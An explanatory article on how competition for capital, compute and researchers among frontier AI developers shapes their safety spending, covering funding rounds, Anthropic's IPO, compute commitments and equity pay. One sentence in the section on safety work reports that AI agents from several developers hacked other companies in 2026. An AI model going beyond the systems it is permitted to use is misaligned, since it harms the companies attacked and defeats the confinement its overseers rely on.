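# How competition for capital and talent among frontier AI developers shapes spending on safety

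## What are frontier AI developers competing for?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. Developers need capital, computing power and researchers who know how to use both to build these models, and a handful of companies compete for all three.

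Safety work, meaning research, testing and safeguards that keep models from causing harm, needs the same money, chips and researchers as work on making models more capable. A chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model at the same time, and a researcher who studies how models fail has less time to improve their capabilities. Competition for money and talent therefore affects how much safety work developers do, though people disagree about whether it increases or reduces it.

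### The competitors

| Developer | Models | Main source of money for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT, in ChatGPT | Private share sales; customers |
| Anthropic | Claude | Share sales, on the stock market since November 2026; customers |
| Google | Gemini | Advertising and cloud business; some share sales |
| Meta | Muse | Advertising; some share sales |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Grok | SpaceX, on the stock market since June 2026 |
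| DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | DeepSeek, Kimi | Private share sales |
| Z.ai, MiniMax (China) | GLM, MiniMax | Listed shares |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Meituan (China) | Qwen, Doubao, LongCat | Online retail, video apps, food delivery |

Commentators disagree about how many frontier developers are in contention. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 November, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google. In July, after Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot had all released cheap and competitive models within eight days, Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* predicted a field of perhaps six or more developers. By any of these counts, each leading developer has at least one close rival.

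The developers differ more clearly in where their money comes from. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to draw on, have paid for their growth largely by selling shares or notes that convert into shares. Each had raised more than $100 billion by the time The Straits Times published *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Until 2026, Google and Meta could pay for AI out of the profits of their existing businesses. That year, Google's parent, Alphabet, enlarged a share offering to $84.75 billion, and Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Meta had just spent more cash in a quarter than its business brought in, for the first time in over a decade.

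So the two groups now overlap, but a fall in the stock market would still hurt them unequally. Google would keep its advertising income. In Pejic's view, a single bear market could have made either OpenAI or Anthropic fall behind. That changed for Anthropic when its listing gave it access to public investors, which OpenAI still lacks. But private investors still backed OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described new investment in November.

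The Chinese developers have far less to spend. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research organisation Epoch AI. They still put pressure on the American companies because they offer capable models at low prices and often let customers download and modify them.

### Capital, compute and researchers

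Compute is the industry's word for computing power. Developers use it to train new AI models, to run many smaller experiments that test which methods work, and to run finished models for customers. This last use, called inference, brings in the revenue.

Analysts measure compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, but both also used their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. These figures are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which do not publish how they divide their chips.

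OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with them directly. SpaceX also supplies a direct competitor. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models.

Developers turn capital into compute through long contracts. A developer must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Under these contracts, called compute commitments, the developer often owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue. A year earlier, it had spent twice its revenue.

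That spending is small compared with what Anthropic has raised. By the end of June 2026 the company had taken in $141.1 billion from investors and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this the most striking new fact about the company. Anthropic probably holds so much partly because suppliers are unlikely to build a data centre for a customer that may be unable to pay in five years.

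Developers also bid against one another for the available computing capacity. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. The price of an hour on an AI chip then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, two developers that start with a fifth of the world's compute between them and expand a third faster than the total hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, a developer could grow faster than the chip factories only by taking capacity from someone else.

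Compute alone does not make a good model. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, yet Meta was trying to catch up. Pejic writes that cash often translates linearly into model quality in frontier AI, but Meta's case suggests that the relation is looser and that much depends on who spends the cash.

Frontier AI developers compete for a small number of researchers. The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* describes a small circle of scientists who mostly studied under the same mentors and later recruited from one another's labs. They are valuable because compute is so expensive. A method that cut Anthropic's costs by a tenth would have saved it about $900 million in the first half of 2026 alone, and a handful of people might find such a method. To recruit leading researchers in 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark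 Zuckerberg, offered enormous pay packages, brought some of them soup in person, and promised that their division would have as much compute as anyone in the industry. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a developer that is short of compute will also struggle to recruit.

Good models attract customers, and both attract investors, whose money pays for the next round of compute and hiring. The cycle can also reverse quickly. Shares in Z.ai had risen by more than 1,100% by mid-July 2026, and the company, which had revenue of $106 million the previous year, was at times valued at about $128 billion. Its shares then fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, as Fortune (2026) reported.

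### How investors put a price on a developer

In a funding round, a company sells investors new shares, or notes convertible into shares, at an agreed price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. The post-money valuation equals the pre-money valuation plus the money raised in the round.

Suppose a developer with 80 million shares raises $1 billion by selling 20 million new ones at $50 each. Its pre-money valuation is 80 million times $50, or $4 billion, and its post-money valuation is $5 billion. The new investors own 20% of the company. A founder with 8 million shares owned 10% before the round and owns 8% after it, a fall that investors call dilution. The founder's shares are still worth $400 million at the round's price.

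Suppose also that customers paid this developer $50 million last month. Its run-rate revenue is twelve times that, or $600 million, even if it took in only $300 million over the past year. Epoch AI notes that some reports multiply a quarter's revenue by four instead, and others count only recurring sales.

Investors like run-rate revenue because it keeps up with fast growth. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. But the measure is easy to misread. In late November, Parekh gave Anthropic a run rate of $81 billion and said OpenAI was heading for about $70 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, equivalent to only $40 billion a year. Growth since September may explain part of the gap, but readers will get a very different idea of OpenAI's size depending on which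 figure they see.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The company must first file a prospectus, called a form S-1 in the United States, that sets out its finances, owners and risks. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the regulator, and it published the prospectus on 26 October. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold at $83, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft but has put off its listing, probably until 2027, so outsiders know much less about its accounts.

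### What counts as safety work

Some safety work is research. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does.

The rest is closer to testing and engineering. Before a release, staff run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Misuse safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering what it produces. Anthropic also runs trusted access programmes to block misuse, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. Monitoring means watching what models do in use, both inside and outside the company. Security staff protect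 the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and try to confine AI agents to the systems they have permission to use. Confinement failed in the summer of 2026, when agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were found to have hacked other companies.

Capability research aims to make models more able. It overlaps with safety work, much of which also improves the product. Alignment researchers did much to develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which became a standard step in making chatbots useful. Customers also want agents that stay within their instructions, and companies want to protect expensive models from theft. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats rogue agents as an ordinary business risk that can hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower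 deployment or lost trust among corporate customers.

Other safety work does little for sales. A dangerous-capability test may delay a launch, a strict filter turns away some honest customers, and research into the risks of models that do not exist yet brings in no revenue this year. If competition reduces safety work, these kinds would probably be cut first, while work that customers notice might even grow. The overlap between safety and reliability work also makes budgets hard to compare, since a developer can make its safety share (the fraction of its compute, staff or money that goes to safety work) look larger by counting reliability work it would have done anyway.

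### Does more money mean more safety work?

One view is that rich developers can afford to spend more on safety. They can hire safety researchers without giving up other staff, rent chips for their experiments, and survive a three-month launch delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued along these lines on the first day of trading in the company's shares. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", WGCU reported.

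The opposing view is that the competition that brings in money also gives developers more to lose by slowing down for safety work. Investors who buy in at a trillion-dollar valuation are counting on years of fast growth, and developers have to pay for compute whether or not a model is ready. A developer that waits three months may lose customers and researchers to a rival that didn't wait, and it risks more by being cautious as the potential rewards grow. On this view, developers end up racing, meaning that they develop faster than they would choose to if their rivals were held to the same pace.

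Anthropic's prospectus gives this view some support. As thezvi reads it, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones, and it will not do most of what it calls "pacing the frontier" (deliberately slowing the development of more capable models) unless the whole industry does the same. This is in tension with Amodei's promise. Neither the prospectus nor the promise is strong evidence of what the company will do, because lawyers write a prospectus to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, and Amodei was speaking at a stock-exchange ceremony.

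The two views can also both be right. A developer might double its safety budget while tripling all its other spending, or hire many more testers but give them half as long to test each model.

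## How do funding rounds at these valuations work, and what do they oblige developers to do?

Until November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares and notes only privately, negotiating the price and terms of each round with a limited group of investors. The table lists their main deals since late 2024, along with SpaceX's IPO and DeepSeek's round. Valuations of private rounds are post-money unless marked otherwise.

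| Date | Company | Deal | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion private round | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion private round | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Private round | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Private round | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion private round | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion private round | $965 billion |
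| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | $75 billion IPO | $1.25 trillion at the February merger with xAI |
| Autumn 2026 | DeepSeek | Private round of $12 billion to $15 billion | – |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | First $11 billion of a round of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion, pre-money |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $93.5 billion IPO and $26 billion private sale | About $1.5 trillion |

OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between October 2024 and March 2026, according to figures in TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Anthropic's rose about as much in the eight months from September 2025. Revenue explains part of this. Shortly before its May round, Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion, up from the $30 billion it had disclosed only weeks earlier (Quartz, 2026). That round lifted its valuation above OpenAI's (O'Brien, *Anthropic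 vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, 2026). SpaceX's valuation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates to the merger, covers rockets and satellites as well as AI.

Investors have since become harder to convince. In September OpenAI asked for at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by 6 November (Nairametrics, 2026). In early December OpenAI was still collecting the rest and had given investors more time (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

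TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) gives some of the reasons. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a month, and critics distrusted its annualised revenue figures. It had also annoyed some backers by presenting the lower valuation as a benefit to them. OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had grown 70% in the third quarter and that its number of business customers had doubled. But investors could now compare it with Anthropic, which was publicly listed. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 17% below Anthropic's valuation at its IPO.

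### Why Anthropic's IPO has two totals

News reports gave the proceeds of Anthropic's IPO as either $107.3 billion or $119.5 billion. Both are right, for different days. All the shares sold at $83:

| Part of the deal | Shares | Proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public offering, as priced on 18 November | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| **Total at pricing** | **1,293 million** | **$107.3 billion** |
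| Underwriters' extra shares | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| **Total at closing on 20 November** | **1,440 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

A private placement is a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. The underwriters are the banks that sell the shares to the public, and they usually have an option to buy more at the IPO price if demand is strong. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) was written before the banks used this option, so its total excludes those extra shares. *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that the option raised IPO proceeds from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold nearly 24 million of the shares and received about $2 billion of the proceeds. Based on the figures in Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), the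 company received about $117.6 billion before fees from the IPO and private placement combined.

The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, counting only the shares outstanding after the sale.

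The share price rose less than the valuation. The IPO price was about 41% above the price in May, while the valuation rose by 55%, from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion. A 41% increase alone would have brought the valuation to about $1.36 trillion, and the new money accounts for most of the remaining difference.

### What a high valuation buys

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so it gave up 14.3% of the company (122/852). An owner who held 10% before the round held 8.6% afterwards. At OpenAI's post-money valuation of a year earlier, $300 billion, raising the same amount would have meant giving up 40.7% of the company, and the 10% owner would have kept 5.9%.

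Developers sold even smaller stakes in later deals. Anthropic sold 6.7% of itself for $65 billion in May and roughly 8% for $117.6 billion in November. If OpenAI completes its $20 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, it will sell only 1.6%.

Borrowing on this scale would be much more expensive than selling shares, which carry no interest and need no repayment. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt trades at a yield of around 8.5%, according to thezvi. At that rate, a loan of $122 billion would cost $10.4 billion a year in interest, slightly more than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing even more expensive.

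Investors expect growth. Someone who buys Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and wants a return of 15% a year needs the company to be worth about $3 trillion after five years, and somewhat more if it keeps issuing shares. A developer can disappoint shareholders without breaking a contract, but it will have a harder time raising money in its next round.

A down round is one in which a private company sells shares at a lower price than in its previous round. If OpenAI needed another $100 billion, it would give up 7.4% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 16.7% at $500 billion. In a down round, earlier investors must also write down their stakes, and many private-share contracts entitle them to extra shares, which dilutes founders and staff further. Employees paid partly in shares lose too. A company that has accepted a very high valuation therefore has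 strong reasons to keep growing into it, or to put off any sale that would reveal a lower one.

OpenAI may face this choice soon. Dina reports that two investors told the Financial Times it might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves quickly. Anthropic cannot put off a new valuation, because its shares trade publicly every day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that they traded at about $82 in late November and above $110 on 1 December.

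### Money that arrives in stages

The headline size of a round can exceed the cash the developer receives at closing. OpenAI (2026) called the $122 billion in its March round "committed capital", and a large part of it came with conditions. Amazon promised $50 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

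That $35 billion is 29% of the round. OpenAI moved its IPO to 2027, a delay its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed to concerns about AI safety. The move also pushed back the date when a listing could release the money. Amazon's other condition rewards OpenAI for making its models more capable. Both conditions give OpenAI a financial reason to move faster, though neither requires it to.

Anthropic has similar arrangements. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon has agreed to provide it with up to $15 billion of financing, in stages of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, finds in Amazon's quarterly report that the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers the capacity, and that it expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing. The second description fits the loan's purpose better, since Anthropic's bills grow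 as the chips come into use. The AI chipmaker AMD has committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, and part of that funding also depends on AMD's equipment going into service.

### Suppliers who invest

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, or 90%. Amazon also rents cloud computing to OpenAI, Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI uses to train its models, and SoftBank is a partner in its data centres. Some of their investment will come back to them as payment for those goods and services.

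If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker has spent only $4 billion to get shares priced at $10 billion. The shares could lose 60% of their value before the chip maker lost money, provided the developer would not have bought the chips otherwise. Suppliers can therefore accept prices that an outside investor would refuse, so a valuation set mostly with suppliers' money is weaker evidence of what a developer is worth. This concern applies less to Anthropic's IPO. The seven companies in its private placement make chips or memory or sell cloud computing, but they paid the same $83 a share as the public.

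Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion. With the $15 billion of staged financing, the total would come to $48 billion. Anthropic must spend more than twice that, at least $110 billion, on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 or pay the difference. Amazon's shares carry no votes, so its influence over Anthropic comes mainly from this contract.

Broadcom, which produces the specialised AI chips that Google designs, has gone further. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the equipment sold, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the debt. If the debt were $40 billion and the equipment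 sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's total exposure could reach about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises reporting by Fortune. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an earlier lease deal of about $36 billion with a similar structure, intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

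Broadcom will also accept notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments. The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a year. If Broadcom converted the full amount instead, it would receive about $49 billion worth of shares, and if slow growth had already halved the share price, Anthropic would have to issue twice as many. The agreement therefore ties the cost of Anthropic's debt to its growth, and raises that cost when Anthropic can least afford it.

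Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own large customers in the same way. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, sees a danger that the guarantees protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If one big developer failed, its chip suppliers would lose a customer, the value of their shares in it, and the money they had guaranteed. Anthropic says an IPO could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

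### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and related instruments, so the company spent far less than $80.7 billion.

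A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a developer $1 billion on a note convertible into 10 million shares, when each share is worth $100. The share price then rises to $300, so the investor can claim shares worth $3 billion. If the developer records the note at its current value, its debt grows by $2 billion and it reports a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left the company. A fall in the share price would have produced a gain. Once the investor converts the note, the debt disappears.

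Anthropic had raised much of its money through notes of this kind before its valuation multiplied, so the increase produced enormous losses on paper. Revaluing the notes accounted for 90% of the half-year loss. Over nine months the net loss reached $104 billion, about $94 billion of it from the same kind of charge, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

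The charge reflects a cost to the other shareholders, who must share the company with noteholders who bought in at a low price, but it takes no money from chips or staff. thezvi suggests treating the notes as already converted, and points out that Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Cash flow and operating profit are far better guides to what the company can afford than the net loss.

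### What the money pays for

Compute takes most of it. In a July presentation to investors, OpenAI forecast its finances for the five years from 2026 to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the main figures:

| OpenAI's forecast, 2026–2030 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $840 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | −$856 billion |
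| Everything else | −$262 billion |
| **Cash outflow to cover** | **−$278 billion** |

Compute makes up 77% of OpenAI's planned spending and alone exceeds its forecast revenue. By 2028, OpenAI would use up the money it raised in March, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

These forecasts change often. In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, meaning that it would spend that much more cash than it took in. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) compares those figures with much lower earlier ones. By December OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast in February, and $40 billion in 2027, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported. The two-year total rose only slightly,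 from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI is spending sooner than it planned and is counting on faster revenue growth to reduce its cash burn in 2027.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and had used up only $9.4 billion of it. OpenAI expects to burn almost five times as much in 2026 alone. In the third quarter, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

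One reason is that Anthropic earns a high margin on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent $2.4 billion serving them in the first half of the year, leaving it about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue before partners' fees, research and other costs. Anthropic put at least $5.9 billion of compute into training, research and its own use of its models.

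The timing of payments also makes Anthropic's finances look better next to OpenAI's. Anthropic relies more on rented capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers itself, according to EconoTimes. Because rent is spread over years and purchases are paid for upfront, some of the gap between the two companies is costs that Anthropic will pay later.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both pay their bills for now. OpenAI held over $100 billion at the end of September. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on the same date, and its IPO added about $117.6 billion before fees.

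### How much compute have they promised to buy?

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. The rest falls due by 2045.

Smaller totals circulated in the weeks before. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported the earliest, from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The first public version left the overall figure blank, so journalists added up the contracts for themselves. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* passed on Fortune's sum, and IBTimes UK passed on one by MarketWatch. The totals differ mainly in what they include:

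| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | 29 September | Deals with six partners over about a decade |
| $542–567 billion | October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $807 billion | 26 October | An outside estimate that mixes firm commitments with possible spending |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases in the amended prospectus |
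| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same measure, updated |

Of the $518 billion, Anthropic owed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, along with $161.2 billion in leases of Broadcom equipment. These total about $414 billion, or 80% of the commitments, and Anthropic must pay almost all of it whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest was more than $20 billion of capacity from AMD and up to $84.5 billion from xAI. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice. By October, its agreements with SpaceX, xAI's owner, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

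The $900.9 billion is the best figure for the scale of Anthropic's plans, but a poor measure of what it would owe if its business collapsed next year. That amount would depend on cancellation terms and on what its suppliers could earn by renting the chips to somebody else.

OpenAI's comparable figure is a spending plan. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a July deck raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026). Some of OpenAI's commitments are not binding. That worried investors in the autumn round, but it would let the company cut back if growth disappointed. OpenAI plans to spend almost twice what Anthropic has contracted for over roughly the same period, to the end of 2030. The gap will probably narrow, because Anthropic is still signing deals.

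### How fixed costs create a need for growth

A developer with fixed compute commitments can't cut its compute bill when sales fall, as it could if it paid only for what it used. A hypothetical developer with revenue of $12 billion and a compute bill of $10 billion earns $2 billion before its other costs. If revenue drops by a quarter, to $9 billion, and the compute bill falls in proportion, to $7.5 billion, the developer still earns $1.5 billion. If the bill stays at $10 billion, it loses $1 billion.

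The commitments also grow each year, so a developer would have trouble paying them even if its revenue stayed flat. Anthropic's contracts to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Revenue must rise by more than half just to cover the average compute bill, before Anthropic pays any staff. In the second quarter the company took in $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio while spending $106 billion a year, it would need about $220 billion in annual revenue, more than three times the current rate.

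Anthropic might well succeed. Its revenue grew by nearly half in one quarter, and it has more customers than its chips can serve. But under the contracts, it has little choice but to try. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has warned its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it.

Booking too little compute is also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third and made an operating loss. In 2025, OpenAI also had to buy costly capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its forecasts, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell to 33% against a target of 46%. Developers that have run short of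 compute have good reason to sign larger contracts, which raise the revenue they will need later.

OpenAI faces this pressure sooner. It forecasts that revenue will triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. But EconoTimes reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. If revenue stayed at that level throughout 2027, OpenAI would take in $55 billion less than it forecasts. Lower usage would save some compute, but OpenAI would still have to scale back its plans or raise tens of billions of dollars more from investors who have already balked at $30 billion.

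The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what it would cost to delay a model out of caution. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 come to nearly $18 billion a quarter, and delaying a new model by three months would not reduce them. The delay would cost much less than $18 billion, since customers would keep paying for existing models and the chips could do other work. Anthropic would mainly lose sales, and its cash reserves could cover several such delays. A developer that was short of cash and halfway through a funding round would find even one much harder to accept.

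A developer whose revenue falls short could also sublet some of its capacity, as SpaceX did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. That works well while chips are scarce. If demand for AI weakened across the industry, several developers would offer spare capacity at once, and none would get a good price. The developer would then have to find savings in what its contracts don't fix, chiefly hiring and how it allocates its chips. Anthropic uses a single pool of compute for training, research and customers, and does not disclose how it decides the split. It could move chips from long-term research to serving paying customers without breaking a contract or announcing a cut.

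## How do high valuations change the competition for researchers?

Hiring is one of the few large costs that a developer can still adjust after signing its compute contracts, and a high valuation makes it cheaper. Frontier developers pay their staff largely in shares. When the share price rises, a developer can offer a researcher higher pay without spending more cash or giving away more of the company.

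### How a valuation becomes pay

A developer that pays in equity promises a new employee shares worth a certain sum at the current price, often as restricted stock units (RSUs). Each unit becomes one share if the employee meets certain conditions. The number of units doesn't change after the grant, so the employee gains or loses with the share price.

Employees earn their shares mainly by staying at the company, a gradual process called vesting. At Anthropic, most RSUs vest over four years, and until November 2026 vesting also depended on the company going public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Many technology companies add a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. Anthropic's lasts six months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. OpenAI decided in 2025 to drop its own six-month cliff.

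Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell. Developers therefore arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. OpenAI held one in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. More than 600 employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, or roughly $11 million each, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, together about a third of the total. Anthropic's staff were more reluctant to sell when the company arranged a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. The IPO price seven months later was $83.

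An IPO lets employees sell their shares in a much larger market, but only in stages. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must use trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Employees, directors and some other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Those shares were worth $26 billion at the IPO price.

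Suppose that a researcher joined Anthropic in September 2025, when its valuation was $183 billion, and received a grant of $1 million. By May 2026 the valuation had risen to $965 billion, 5.27 times as much, so the grant would seem to be worth $5.27 million. But Anthropic had issued more shares in the meantime. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the share price in each round, adjusted for a later stock split, and the number of shares follows from it:

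| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation | $183 billion | $965 billion |
| Price per share | $14.10 | $58.90 |
| Number of shares (valuation ÷ price) | 13.0 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Grant, ignoring dilution | $1 million | $5.27 million |
| **Grant, allowing for dilution** | **$1 million** | **$4.18 million** |

The grant came to about 70,900 shares. In May they were worth $4.18 million, a fifth less than an estimate based on the valuation alone, and at the IPO price they would have been worth $5.89 million. Real grants differ a little from this example because Anthropic's board sets its own price for employees' shares.

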